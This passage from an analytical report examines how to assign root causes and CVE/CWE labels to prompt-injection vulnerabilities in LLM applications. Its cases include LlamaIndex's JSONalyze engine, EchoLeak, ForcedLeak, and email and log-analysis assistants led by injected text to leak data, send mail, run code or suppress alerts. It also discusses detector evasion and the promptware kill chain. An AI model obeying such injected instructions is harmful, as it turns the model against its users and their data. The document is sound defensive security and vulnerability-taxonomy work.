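People who ask for "the" root cause often want to know which component failed to do its job. In the broken-rule test, the analyst lists what each component should have done and assigns the root cause to the one that didn't do it.

The rule for the database is clear, because an engine that only answers questions has no reason to let a query create files. The rule for the model depends on what the product's designers could expect, even when the chain and the evidence are the same. If they should have expected the model to keep to the user's question whatever the data contained, then the model and the engine each broke a rule, and the test gives two causes. If nobody can expect a model to resist injected text, then the model broke no rule, and the only cause is the database flaw, because the engine treated the model's output as trustworthy.

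Which link an analyst calls the root cause depends heavily on what they expect of the model. When a visitor types a malicious command into an ordinary web form, nobody calls the visitor a defective component, because the developer should have known that visitors may type anything. An analyst who sees the model as another visitor will look for the first component that trusted it, while one who sees the model as part of the product will hold it to a standard of its own. The two views disagree about whether injection is a defect at all.

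Public vulnerability records often take one view of the root cause without arguing for it. NVD's *CVE-2024-3402 Detail* (2024), the US National Vulnerability Database's entry on the chat interface ChuanhuChatGPT, attributes the flaw to the application, which did not properly clean or check the model's output despite efforts to check users' input. The entry labels the weakness cross-site scripting. CVE-2024-12911 is officially labeled SQL injection, and OSV's *GHSA-jmgm-gx32-vp4w* (2025) adds a label for creating temporary files in a folder with insecure permissions. None of these labels refers to the model's obedience to injected instructions, but a label alone doesn't show whether its author considered the model's role.

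Expectations about ordinary code can shift too. In June 2024 the security company HiddenLayer reported another component to LlamaIndex, one that has a model write Python code to answer questions about a table. The component was supposed to run only safe code, but it allowed a data-analysis library that can load a remote file and run whatever the file contains. An attacker could hide an instruction in a table that makes the model write code to load such a file. HiddenLayer's *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024) classifies this as code injection and scores its severity at 7.8 out of 10. LlamaIndex replied the same day that its security policy exempts code in its experimental package from CVEs, and that its documentation warns users to take precautions. Whether an analyst finds a broken rule therefore depends on whether they go by the functions' names, "safe_eval"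 and "safe_exec", or by the vendor's policy.

It helps to write down where each rule comes from, such as the vendor's documentation, a security standard or common practice. In EchoLeak, for instance, the rule for the injection detector comes from Microsoft's design, whatever one thinks is fair to expect of the model behind it.

### Looking at the patch

In the fix test, the analyst finds the code change that stopped the attack and assigns the cause to the component that the developer changed. This requires no theory of what models should do, and anyone can repeat it where the code is public.

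For ChuanhuChatGPT, the fix test clearly places the root cause in the message display, which had a conventional cross-site scripting flaw. The developers display messages with a ready-made chat component that can sanitise web code, but they had turned the sanitising off. The repair that Ma and colleagues describe turned it back on.

The LlamaIndex patch is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues report that the developers restricted the database with SQLite's authorizer, which can block attaching a file while still allowing ordinary reads. Under the fix test, that makes the database flaw the cause.

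LlamaIndex's changelog for 6 December 2024, however, describes the change in version 0.12.3 as moving the JSONalyze engine to the experimental package, and OSV lists that version as the first fixed release. LlamaIndex left a notice in the engine's old location that directs users to the experimental package, warns that the engine "allows for arbitrary file creation" and tells them to run it in a secure environment. NVD's *CVE-2024-12911 Detail* (2025) tags one code change as the patch but gives the fixed version as 0.5.1, which OSV lists as an affected version of the main package. That number may belong to the experimental package, which the changelog shows at version 0.5.2 on 17 December.

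Both accounts would be true if the developers had moved the engine and restricted the database at about the same time. The warning would then be out of date or merely cautious. If version 0.12.3 only moved the engine, it removed the danger from the main package but left it in the experimental one. An analyst could find out which happened by running each version on an isolated machine with a query that attaches a harmless file.

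The verdict depends on whether the developers restrict the database or move the code to the experimental package. Restricting the database changes the component that did the harm. Moving the code changes what users can expect, because under the policy LlamaIndex had described to HiddenLayer six months earlier, a flaw in that package doesn't qualify for a CVE. There would then be no repaired component for the fix test to identify, and the broken-rule test might give a different result for the same code.

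Even a clear patch is weak evidence of what was wrong, because developers fix what they can reach without too much effort. LlamaIndex connects to models from many companies, and its maintainers can't retrain any of them. The ChuanhuChatGPT developers already had a tested protection and only needed to switch it back on. If the fix test assigns nearly every case of this kind to conventional code, that is partly because conventional code is what the people writing the patches control.

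The method of checking patches can introduce the same preference. Ma and colleagues replayed fixed malicious outputs without running a live model, so a developer who had only reworded the prompt or switched to a more resistant model would have failed their tests. That is reasonable for a study of how to repair the surrounding code, which is how they describe their purpose, but their tests can't show whether a change to the model would have stopped the original attack.

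A patch may also change a link that broke no rule, as blocking all outside email would have done in EchoLeak. When a company fixes a service on its own servers and publishes no details, as Microsoft did, the fix test cannot identify the root cause.

Anyone who records a single root cause for a mixed chain should also record the test used to identify it. The tests give the following results for the LlamaIndex engine and its hypothetical extension.

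| Test | Original chain: injection and database flaw | With the shell tool added | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Both | Injection only | Whether the attacker has another route |
| Credit sharing | Injection 1/2, database flaw 1/2 | Injection 2/3, database flaw 1/6, shell flaw 1/6 | How the analyst divides the chain into players and defines the harm |
| Smallest fix | Either one | Injection alone, or both sinks together | Whether a repair for the injection exists |
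| Broken rule, if the model should resist injected text | Both | All three | The source of the rule |
| Broken rule, if nobody can expect it to | Database flaw | Both sinks | The source of the rule |
| Fix | Database flaw if the patch restricted SQLite, none if it only moved the engine | No verdict until somebody patches it | What the developers control and can afford to change |

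## Is prompt injection itself a vulnerability?

The broken-rule test gave two different results for the LlamaIndex engine because the answer depends on whether anyone can expect a model to resist injected text. Security practitioners have argued about this publicly since at least 2025. If they conclude that nobody can expect it, most mixed chains will count as conventional cases.

### One email, three bugs

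In his November 2025 blog post *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Joseph Thacker says that, despite the title, injection can be a vulnerability but is almost never the root cause. Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, used to treat injection as a vulnerability but now sees it mostly as a way to deliver an attack. He estimates that in about 95% of cases, the real defect is what the application lets the model do with its output.

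His example is an assistant that answers questions about a user's email. Anyone can email the user, so the model reads untrusted text in normal use. In each of his three bugs, a stranger's email contains instructions that the assistant follows when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. The first bug leaks data through an image address, as in EchoLeak. In the second, the assistant can send email and sends the summary to the attacker. In the third, it can fetch web pages and requests a page on the attacker's server, with the summary in the address.

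Thacker would fix each bug differently. The application should ask the user before loading anything external, or load images only from a short list of trusted sites. The user should approve every outgoing email. The safest fix for the web requests is to remove web access, the next best is to require approval, and a third option is to fetch only addresses the user has supplied. Closing one route leaves the other two open, so a developer who receives three reports titled "prompt injection" can't tell from the titles what to change. Thacker asks researchers to name the bug instead, for example as unauthorised email sending by an AI agent.

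A model that ignored the stranger's message would close all three routes, so by the removal test the injection is a cause of each. Thacker answers that no such model is available. He recommends the common practice of telling the model, in its standing instructions, to disregard commands found in content, but says attackers can usually get around it.

A harder problem for Thacker's argument is that the second and third bugs may contain no conventional flaw. An ordinary mail program sends what its user tells it to send without asking for approval, and nobody considers that a defect. The missing approval step becomes a defect only because a stranger can steer the model that writes the message. Thacker has good reason to direct developers to that step, but a researcher who therefore classified the bug as conventional would be attributing to ordinary software an error that exists only because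 of the model. The image bug is closer to a conventional flaw, since loading images from a stranger's content was risky before language models existed.

Thacker's 95% figure doesn't establish how many cases fall on each side. He offers no data set, and his experience comes from bounty work, which rewards people for showing harm. Injections that have no further effect, or only produce a bad answer, are probably rarer in that work than in everyday use.

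### When the harm is a wrong judgement

Thacker makes an exception for applications in which the model's judgement is the product. He imagines an assistant that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write text into the logs tells the model to ignore a real threat, and it raises no alert. Thacker thinks no control in the surrounding software could prevent this, because the only check would be a person reviewing every alert, which would defeat the assistant's purpose. He would treat the injection here as a vulnerability on its own, and he advises developers to improve the prompt, the input filters and the model's training, then accept the remaining risk.

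He slightly overstates the case. A developer could run rule-based alarms alongside the model and let the model add alerts but never cancel them. An injection could then hide only the threats that the rules miss. But the customer presumably bought the assistant to catch them, so the exception still holds for those threats.

David C's recruitment example, in which a candidate hides an instruction in a CV, belongs to the same group. So do two court cases described in Smith's *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (2026). In Brazil, lawyers put a sentence into a petition telling the court's AI system to contest it only superficially, and the system flagged and blocked it. In Connecticut, a claimant without a lawyer hid white text in his filings that told any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court said that it didn't use AI to review filings, and he lost his electronic filing privileges.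 Neither attempt is known to have changed a decision, so the cases show only that people try this. Smith thinks a more likely target is the opposing solicitor, who may load the other side's documents into a summarising tool. An attack on that tool would not need an unsafe command or a leaking image to succeed.

### The parallel with SQL injection

Daniel Miessler (2025) replied to Thacker the same month in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* He first makes the best case he can for Thacker's view, using the analogy of a hose that carries poisoned water into a garden. The hose is the delivery mechanism, the poison is the attack, and the plants' susceptibility to poison is the vulnerability. Miessler finds this compelling but thinks it gives prompt injection the wrong role.

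He argues mainly from consistency. MITRE lists SQL injection as a weakness, CWE-89, and nobody dismisses it as merely a way to deliver an attack. It counts as a weakness because the database treats a user's input as part of a command. A language model likewise treats a user's input as instructions, so he thinks prompt injection should also be classed as a weakness.

David C accepts that prompt injection resembles SQL injection but considers the comparison dangerous, because developers who rely on it will expect a fix as complete as parameterised queries, and he doubts prompt injection will ever have one. The reason, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), is that SQL has a formal grammar, so a parser can tell code from data, whereas natural language has none and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.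 Miessler also says in a note to his post that the situation is much worse than SQL injection because human speech has nothing like a parameterised query.

The missing remedy doesn't refute Miessler, but it changes who is at fault. With SQL injection, the vulnerability is in the application because the developer failed to use the safe way the database offers to pass values. A developer who puts an email into a prompt had no equally safe way to do it. David C's definition of prompt injection deals with this by including a second step, in which developers treat the model's response as if a robust boundary had protected it from the untrusted content. Developers can correct that mistake even if nobody can correct the model. He can therefore call injection a class of application vulnerability while advising that language models may be a poor fit for systems whose security can't tolerate the remaining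 risk.

Buffer overflows may be a better precedent for Miessler than SQL injection. In a buffer overflow, data runs past the space a program has reserved for it and can control the program. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) traces this to storing code and data in the same memory. Each protective measure stopped only certain patterns of attack, and a full defence needed changes to hardware, operating environments and programming languages together. Security people called overflows vulnerabilities throughout, so the label has never depended on a complete fix. However, they usually recorded an overflow against the program that failed to check a length, seldom against the computer design that made the mistake so dangerous. By that precedent, an injection record would name the application that trusted the model's output.

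The comparison with SQL injection is also still useful for planning. David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and that better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears generative AI will follow the same pattern. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ, in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, likewise argues that developers can learn from the defence against SQL injection, even though its specific remedy doesn't work for prompt injection.

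### Can anyone fix the model?

The two sides agree on the factual point that no one can make current models reliably ignore injected text. Thacker writes that injection may be unavoidable. Miessler reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him he thought solving it would take a fundamental advance in computer science. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, describes broad agreement in the field that the problem is "not solvable, only containable" in any practical sense. In June, Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for the security company Pillar Security, called it an unsolved architectural problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

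The strongest claim is mathematical. A transformer, the design behind current language models, converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and instructions and data share the same embedding space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* proves that this makes perfect prevention impossible if the architecture doesn't enforce a separation between control and data. A model that obeyed one injection in a million would still fall short of perfect prevention, but it would be much safer than today's models, at least against an attacker who can't try a million times. The proof also doesn't cover future architectures that enforce the separation.

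Researchers are working on several such designs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists blocks of text that the model can read but not act on, attention mechanisms that account for where each passage came from, and external programs that decide which content may authorise an action. The last of these changes the system around the model rather than the model itself. By the survey's standard, a mature solution would let a model use information from untrusted text without letting that text change its goals, permissions or rules for using tools.

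Thacker's exception would still apply to a design that met this test. An application can give untrusted text to a second model that has no tools, so that an injection can't send mail or run a command. But the injection could still cause that model to pass the rest of the system a false report that an attack in the logs was harmless. *SoK* similarly points out that the strongest guarantees now available cover the flow of control and data through a system but don't stop the model from confusing instructions with data.

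### Treating injections like malware

If nobody can fix the model, reporting each successful injection to the vendor may do little good. Michael Bargury argued this in April 2025 in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. Vendors had asked researchers to report injections privately, as they would an ordinary vulnerability. Bargury objected that blocking one prompt protects almost nobody, since another will work, often the same day, and that calling the problem fixed misleads the people who have to defend against it.

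Bargury argues that a successful injection demonstrates a choice the vendor has made about how much its agent can do. An agent that can do more for its user can also do more for an attacker who takes control of it. Some vendors have built open-ended agents that operate a computer, while others have limited how their assistants browse the web, and customers can't judge these choices without seeing what can go wrong. He compares injections to malware, an inherent risk of any general-purpose operating system. When researchers find a new malware variant, they publish its hash, a short code that identifies the file, so that others can block it. They don't report each variant privately to Microsoft or Apple.

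The comparison is weaker in practice. A hash identifies one exact file, and attackers can alter a file to escape it, but rewording a sentence takes even less effort. A public list of injections would therefore work better as evidence of risk, which is mostly how Bargury wants to use it, than as a blocklist.

He still wants private disclosure for mistakes that a vendor can correct, as long as reports concern the agent's architecture and not a particular prompt. EchoLeak shows that this rule can be hard to apply. An attacker could have reworded the email, but the gap in the link filter and the route through Teams were specific errors that Microsoft could repair. Publicly demonstrating the email would have exposed both. Aim Labs reported the whole chain privately and published after the fix, which is the better course whenever an injection depends on a flaw the vendor can repair.

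His position would also change vulnerability counts. Fifty prompts that all get one agent to send mail to strangers would demonstrate the same architectural decision, so a catalogue that followed his principle would list them as one entry.

### Injection as the first stage of an attack

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, place injection in a longer sequence. Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman, Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi borrow the idea of a kill chain, which security teams use to divide an intrusion into stages, and use "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware inside an application. Their chain has seven stages:

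1. Initial access, in which the attacker's text gets into the model's prompt.
2. Privilege escalation, in which the text overcomes the model's refusals or its developer's rules (jailbreaking).
3. Reconnaissance, in which the text has the model find out what it can reach.
4. Persistence, in which the text survives in a memory or data store.
5. Command and control, in which the model keeps fetching new orders from the attacker.
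6. Lateral movement to other users, agents or systems.
7. Actions on the objective, such as stealing data.

They applied this scheme to 36 incidents and research demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Period | Incidents | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
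| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 |

None of the attacks went beyond five stages. The figures come from the February 2026 version of the paper, which gives inconsistent counts of attacks with four or more stages. The abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction at least 15, which may be the number for the last period alone, but adding up the individual incidents gives 22, or 61%. Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown longer over time, but the jump from 2023 rests on three incidents, and the later change, from 7 of 12 to 15 of 21, is small for samples of this size. They also chose prominent cases, many of them built by researchers to show what was possible, so 61% isn't an estimate for attacks in general.

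A long chain in this sense doesn't necessarily include a conventional flaw, because Brodt and colleagues count stages of an attacker's progress, and several defects can fall within one stage. They give EchoLeak four stages: the email, the mixing of outside and inside text by Copilot's search, the email's survival in the mailbox, and the theft of data. The gap in the link filter, the automatic loading of images and the Teams service, which were three separate links in the earlier map, all fall within the last stage. The email's survival in the mailbox counts as a stage, although any email normally stays there. An analyst therefore can't use the 22 cases as a count of chains with a conventional flaw.

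Brodt and colleagues also consider the injection stage complete once the text is inside the model's prompt, whether or not the model obeys. Under the definition used here, text that the model ignores is only an attempted injection. Researchers using the two schemes can therefore get different counts, because only Brodt's scheme records "initial access" when a system lets hostile text in but resists it.

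The description of injection in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) changed between versions. The January 2026 subtitle described prompt injections evolving into "a multi-step malware". The February subtitle refers to a malware "delivery mechanism", a phrase Thacker also uses. However, Brodt and colleagues disagree with Thacker about the root cause. Like Miessler, they attribute it to the lack of separation between instructions and user input, while Thacker attributes it to the application's permissions.

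Their practical advice is nonetheless close to Thacker's. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a Lawfare essay, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) say that nobody can fix injection in current language models, so defenders should assume that attackers will gain initial access and should break the chain at a later stage. Two of the 36 cases support looking beyond the model. In attacks on Anthropic's computer-use agent and on the coding agent Devin, the injection only got the attacker's code running. Ordinary malware then kept control of the machine without further use of a model.

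The later stages have weak points as well. In ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, researchers found that an attacker could spend $5 to buy an expired domain that was still on the permitted list, then send customer data there. A short list of trusted sites is one of Thacker's fixes for the image bug, but Salesforce's list failed because nobody had maintained it.

The security company Kodem replied to the January version in *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem*. Kodem thinks the malware analogy is overdone and the architectural controls need more detail, and it wants engineers to treat the model as an untrusted component. As a vendor, it has an interest in selling such controls. The February version rates 21 classes of defence, many of them architectural, which answers at least part of the complaint. It classes only one of the defences aimed mainly at initial access as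 outright prevention. That defence separates instructions from data by using a second model or by transforming their embeddings differently, and the paper rates it as difficult to deploy and restrictive for users.

### Does an unfixable property count as a defect?

Both sides expect the model to stay vulnerable to injected text, so their remaining disagreement is about terminology. Miessler uses the example of the Pope, arguing that having to walk among thousands of people is a vulnerability even if the Pope accepts it because his mission requires it. He considers the objection that closeness to a crowd is only operational exposure, and that the vulnerability would be poor screening or a lack of bulletproof glass. This objection matches Thacker's view of the email assistant, in which the approval step corresponds to the glass.

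Miessler answers that calling closeness a vulnerability keeps people looking for alternatives, such as a body double or a hologram. With language models, the alternatives might be signed instructions or separation in hardware. This is a reason to find the label useful, but it doesn't show that the label is correct. Thacker also has a practical reason for his position, since vague labels lead developers to make the wrong fix. Miessler concedes this point for bounty programmes. He thinks a report to one should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact, because these programmes deal with acute problems, while security teams have to consider risk as a whole.

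Paras Patil of the consultancy Opcito takes a firmer position in *Prompt injection is not a vulnerability* (2026). He calls injection a design property that follows directly from how language models process information, and says that treating it like a classic injection bug creates false expectations. But under the official definition, a weakness is a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it to do damage, whether or not anyone can repair it. A property inherent in a component can therefore still make a product vulnerable, and the product's owner can always remove the harm by taking away the model's access, even if that makes the product less useful.

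The definition does exclude injections that do no damage, such as the pirate poem. Vendors also seem to judge injections by their impact. In January 2026, according to the blog HackingPassion, Microsoft closed several reports about Copilot by the engineer John Russell, saying they did not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Russell had reported, among other things, that injection could leak the assistant's standing instructions and that commands could be run inside its sandbox, an isolated area meant to contain them. About a week later, Microsoft patched Reprompt, a chain that let an attacker keep extracting a user's data. Russell said that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same methods. If so, a model's tendency to obey injected instructions is not entirely a fixed limit of the technology, and a vendor can be more or less responsible for it.

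Much of the confusion comes from using "prompt injection" to mean the attacker's text, the model's tendency to obey it, and the resulting flaw in a product. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* defines an attack vector as a means of exploiting vulnerabilities, which fits the attacker's text. The tendency to obey is a model-specific weakness, whether or not anyone can fix it. In *Series*, an index of his posts, Simon Willison, who coined the term, describes prompt injection as a class of vulnerabilities in software built on language models, which places the vulnerability in the product.

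When these three meanings are kept separate, Thacker's assistant has one model-specific weakness and three vulnerabilities, each with its own fix. An analyst can record the weakness for all three vulnerabilities without telling the developer to fix the model. In the log-analysis assistant, the model's tendency to follow injected instructions may be the only weakness to record.

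## How the CVE and CWE rules treat a mixed chain

An analyst who has separated the model's weakness from the vulnerabilities it leads to still has to fit both into the CVE and CWE systems. The CVE rules help determine how many entries a chain gets, and the CWE guidance helps in choosing the weakness for each entry. Both steps affect a count of model-specific vulnerabilities, because the weakness labels determine what share of the entries are model-specific.

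### Which links make an entry

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier, gets the first chance to assign a CVE identifier. It must follow the CNA operational rules, and version 4.2.0 of those rules took effect on 25 August 2026. The CVE Program doesn't apply rule changes to records it has already published, so data covering several years include records made under different rules.

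Under Rule 4.1.2, CNAs should not treat a behaviour as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. This excludes harmless cases such as the pirate poem.

Under Rule 4.1.6, getting past an inherently imperfect detector is normally not a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or the implementation contains a specific vulnerability. The EchoLeak researchers worded their email to pass Microsoft's injection detector, and that step alone would not normally qualify for an entry. Copilot's link filter is a harder case because it missed one way of writing links, which looks more like a specific error than the general difficulty of recognising hostile text. Someone could also argue that injection detectors are fundamentally ineffective against a persistent attacker, and the rules don't define "fundamentally ineffective".

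Three more rules govern how CNAs count the vulnerabilities in a chain. Under rule 4.1.9, CNAs should consider whether the candidates are independently fixable, meaning a developer can repair one without repairing the other. Under rule 4.1.10, they should count interdependent conditions that cause a vulnerability as one vulnerability. The rule's example is a buffer overflow that happens only when an integer overflow happens. Rule 4.2.15 is stricter and forbids separate identifiers for vulnerabilities that fully depend on each other.

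An analyst can decide whether the LlamaIndex flaw is one vulnerability or two by asking whether each defect would be a vulnerability by itself. To test a defect, the analyst supposes that the owner has repaired everything else in the chain and checks whether an attacker could still do harm. Without this test, the rules seem to conflict. The developers could restrict the database without touching the model, which suggests two vulnerabilities, but the attack needs both defects, which suggests one. The rules don't include the test, but it follows from combining 4.1.2 with 4.1.9.

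Once the developers restrict the database, injected text can still make the model write a strange query, but the query can't create a file. If the query also can't reach anyone else's data, no harm remains and the chain gets one CVE entry. The hypothetical version with a shell tool gets two entries because each sink can still be exploited after the developers fix the other, even though both need the same injection.

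| Case | Harm left after a partial repair | Entries under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate poem | There was none to begin with | None |
| LlamaIndex, original chain | None, if queries reach nobody else's data | One |
| LlamaIndex with the shell tool | The unrepaired sink still works | Two |
| Port tool | Other programs can still call the server if only one client changes | One for the server, and possibly one for a client that hides the argument from the user |
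| Thacker's email assistant | Closing one route leaves two open | Three |
| EchoLeak, with only the Teams route closed | The clickable link still works | One or two |

CVE rule 4.2.8 allows two ways of assigning identifiers to EchoLeak. When a fix is incomplete, a CNA may treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability with its own identifier or keep using the old one. Microsoft published a single record for the chain.

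Rule 4.2.12 recommends assigning a single identifier if a CNA isn't sure whether two issues are independently fixable. If the CNA isn't sure whether an issue is a vulnerability, rule 4.4.3 recommends assigning an identifier anyway, so that people can discuss the issue under a common name. A cautious CNA will therefore record more borderline injections but fewer separate defects within each chain.

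Version 4.2.0 also expands the guidance on insecure defaults. CNAs should treat default settings as vulnerabilities when they cause surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, and may exclude defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented. Copilot's default of searching outside emails together with internal files could plausibly count as a vulnerability under this guidance. A well-documented settings change by an authorised user is normally not a vulnerability. For example, a user who switches off an MCP client's approval prompts has not exposed a new vulnerability in the client.

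### Who gets to decide

CNAs can interpret the rule on security impact differently. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck published CVE-2026-126767, a flaw that let a logged-in user of OpsTree's REMS product make its chat assistant reveal its standing instructions. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in the vulnerability database of Luxembourg's incident response centre, reproduces the record. VulnCheck rated the flaw medium severity and argued that the leak would help attackers write further injections. Microsoft had closed John Russell's report of a similar leak in Copilot, saying it did not qualify.

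If a supplier declines to assign an identifier for a public issue, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the organisation that supervises the supplier's group of CNAs must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign the identifier. If the issue isn't public yet, a researcher who disagrees with the supplier has to use the dispute procedure.

Suppliers also decide which flaws they record. OpenAI's (2025) assignment policy covers technical vulnerabilities found outside the company's standard internal security processes. An injection flaw that staff find and fix through those processes falls outside the policy, so its absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of how often such flaws occur.

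### The same mistake in several products

If fifty products include the same library with a command injection flaw, Rule 4.2.13 requires one identifier for all fifty. If fifty developers make the same mistake separately, each product should get its own identifier. For example, the port tool and the Git server that Tenable described have the same type of flaw but separate CVE numbers. The number of CVE records can therefore differ from the number of affected products.

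Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. If there is a secure way to use that functionality or specification, each vulnerable implementation must get its own identifier. If there is no secure way, one identifier must cover them all. If the CNA is uncertain, it should assign separate ones.

The rule doesn't mention language models, and how it applies to them depends on what counts as a secure way to use one. An application vendor can use a model fairly safely by withholding private data and powerful tools after the model has read outside text. If that counts as a secure way, each application that fails to do so gets its own entry. But if a secure way means letting a model read untrusted text and then act freely, none exists at present, and a CNA could argue that one identifier should cover every affected application.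 CIRCL's list of 29 records for prompt injection suggests that CNAs have in practice assigned entries product by product.

### Closing reports as duplicates

Bug bounty hunters complain that companies close reports of different bugs as duplicates because the reports all use the term "prompt injection". With Thacker's email assistant, one hunter might report the leak through an image, another the unauthorised email and a third the web request, after using nearly the same injected text. A company that treats the injection as the bug will credit only one of them.

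Under the CVE rules, the three reports describe separate vulnerabilities because the vendor can fix each route separately. The vendor could reply that a single change, blocking the model from reading strangers' email, would close all three routes. Whether issues are independently fixable can therefore depend on which fix the analyst has in mind, and rule 4.2.12 recommends a single identifier where that leaves real doubt.

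Bounty programmes set their own payment rules, which don't have to follow the CVE Program's. A hunter can still make a report less likely to be marked as a duplicate by naming the action the application should have prevented, the component that allowed it and a fix that would close this route but leave the others open. If two reports differ only in the wording of the injection, the company is right to treat them as one, as Michael Bargury's argument implies.

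### Separating the weakness from its surroundings

Once the analyst knows how many entries there are, they assign each one a weakness. CWE guidance calls this root cause mapping. The analyst identifies the error behind the vulnerability and leaves out the attack's prerequisites and technical impact, which descriptions usually also contain. In MITRE's sample sentence, an insecure direct object reference lets an unauthenticated attacker read sensitive data and run commands with administrator rights. The weakness is the insecure reference, which means the program uses an identifier from a request without checking that the requester may see the item. The attacker's lack of a login is a prerequisite, and reading the data and running commands are impacts.

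Mixed chains are hard to divide in this way because "prompt injection" can name either an attack or a weakness. The LlamaIndex record describes "SQL injection via prompt injection". One analyst may read "via prompt injection" as the attacker's route and label only the SQL injection, while another may read it as a weakness and add CWE-1427. MITRE has contributed to the uncertainty, because its entry for CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, lists "prompt injection" as an alternative name but also describes the phrase as attack-oriented and says it applies to changed prompts whether this weakness or another one allowed the change.

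The guidance also recommends specific labels over general ones. CWE classifies weaknesses, from most general to most specific, as pillars, classes, bases and variants. Analysts should use a base or variant where an accurate one exists and a class only where none does. CWE-1427 and CWE-78 (operating-system command injection) are bases, while CWE-77 (command injection in general) is a class, so a record for the port tool should use CWE-78 rather than CWE-77. CWE tips also advise analysts to check the label with a colleague who has different skills and experience, which would help where one person knows models and the other knows databases.

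Rule 5.1.7 requires CNAs to state at least one type or cause in a CVE record, recommends using CWE for this, and allows more than one. Since the August revision, a CNA that can't yet determine the cause may publish without one but must add it when it has enough information. For the original LlamaIndex chain, a single CVE record listing both CWE-1427 and CWE-89 (SQL injection) would follow the rules.

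The order of the labels is less certain. In MITRE's terms, a primary weakness directly creates the conditions for a resultant one, as an integer overflow does for a buffer overflow. A prompt injection supplies the input that exploits the LlamaIndex database flaw, but it doesn't create the flaw in this sense, because the engine's permissions were already too broad.

A mixed chain may therefore be closer to MITRE's composite, in which several weaknesses must be present at once and none comes first. MITRE already treats cross-site request forgery as a composite. In that attack, a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in, and the site accepts it as the visitor's own. One component MITRE lists is CWE-441, unintended proxy or intermediary, which resembles David C's confusable deputy. As of late October 2026, MITRE listed no chain or composite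 containing CWE-1427 or CWE-1426, so analysts had no official combination to copy.

### CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection

CWE-1427 describes an error in how a product builds prompts from outside data, which leaves the model unable to distinguish the user's input from the product developer's directions. An analyst can therefore use the label without claiming that the model's developer made a mistake.

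Since December 2025, MITRE has stated that prompt injection can be either a primary or a resultant weakness. It would be primary in an application that pastes a visitor's text into its prompt and then runs the model's reply as code. It would be resultant if an earlier error, such as a missing access check, let an outsider edit the developer's stored instructions. An analyst therefore can't determine from MITRE's entry alone whether to record prompt injection as the root cause of a particular chain.

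In its mapping notes, MITRE asks analysts to make sure that the problem is improper neutralisation while the product builds the prompt, a restriction that could affect most of the cases discussed so far. If the main concern is that the product built the prompt from third-party sources it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", the root cause might be a different weakness. MITRE says the same of jailbreaking and of secrets that a developer accidentally puts in a prompt. The note remained after MITRE released version 5.0 of the catalogue on 28 October 2026.

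The note doesn't give an alternative for indirect injection. It is also hard to reconcile with the longer description in the same entry, where MITRE warns that retrieved documents and other external sources may be malicious. EchoLeak arguably fits either passage, since Copilot retrieved a stranger's email that it should not have mixed with private files and put it into a prompt with no reliable boundary.

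One CNA, VulDB, has dealt with this by assigning two labels to CVE-2026-123653, a flaw in how the DeepSeek-Reasonix agent loads documents into its memory. The labels are CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. CWE-349 describes the retrieval problem well, but the record does not indicate which label is primary.

### CWE-1426, the entry for unchecked output

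CWE-1426 applies when a product uses a generative model whose output it can't directly control and doesn't check that the output meets the product's security, content or privacy policy. This seems to describe many mixed chains exactly, including those in which a program passes the model's reply straight to a shell.

The April 2025 version of CWE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* discourages using the entry for real vulnerabilities, because MITRE may change it substantially and people often misinterpret it. MITRE asks analysts to check first whether the root cause is a better-known weakness. If a program feeds model output to something that runs code, MITRE suggests CWE-94, code injection. If the program should have encoded the output, MITRE suggests CWE-116, improper encoding. For "most cases" of prompt injection, it suggests CWE-77, ordinary command injection.

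That last suggestion probably predates the specific entry. MITRE published CWE-1426 in July 2024, when it also added an example of prompt injection to CWE-77, and published CWE-1427 in November. The suggestion was still on the page five months later. An analyst who relied on the notes to CWE-1426 would have labelled an injection conventional, while one who searched the catalogue for "prompt injection" would have found CWE-1427 and labelled the same injection model-specific.

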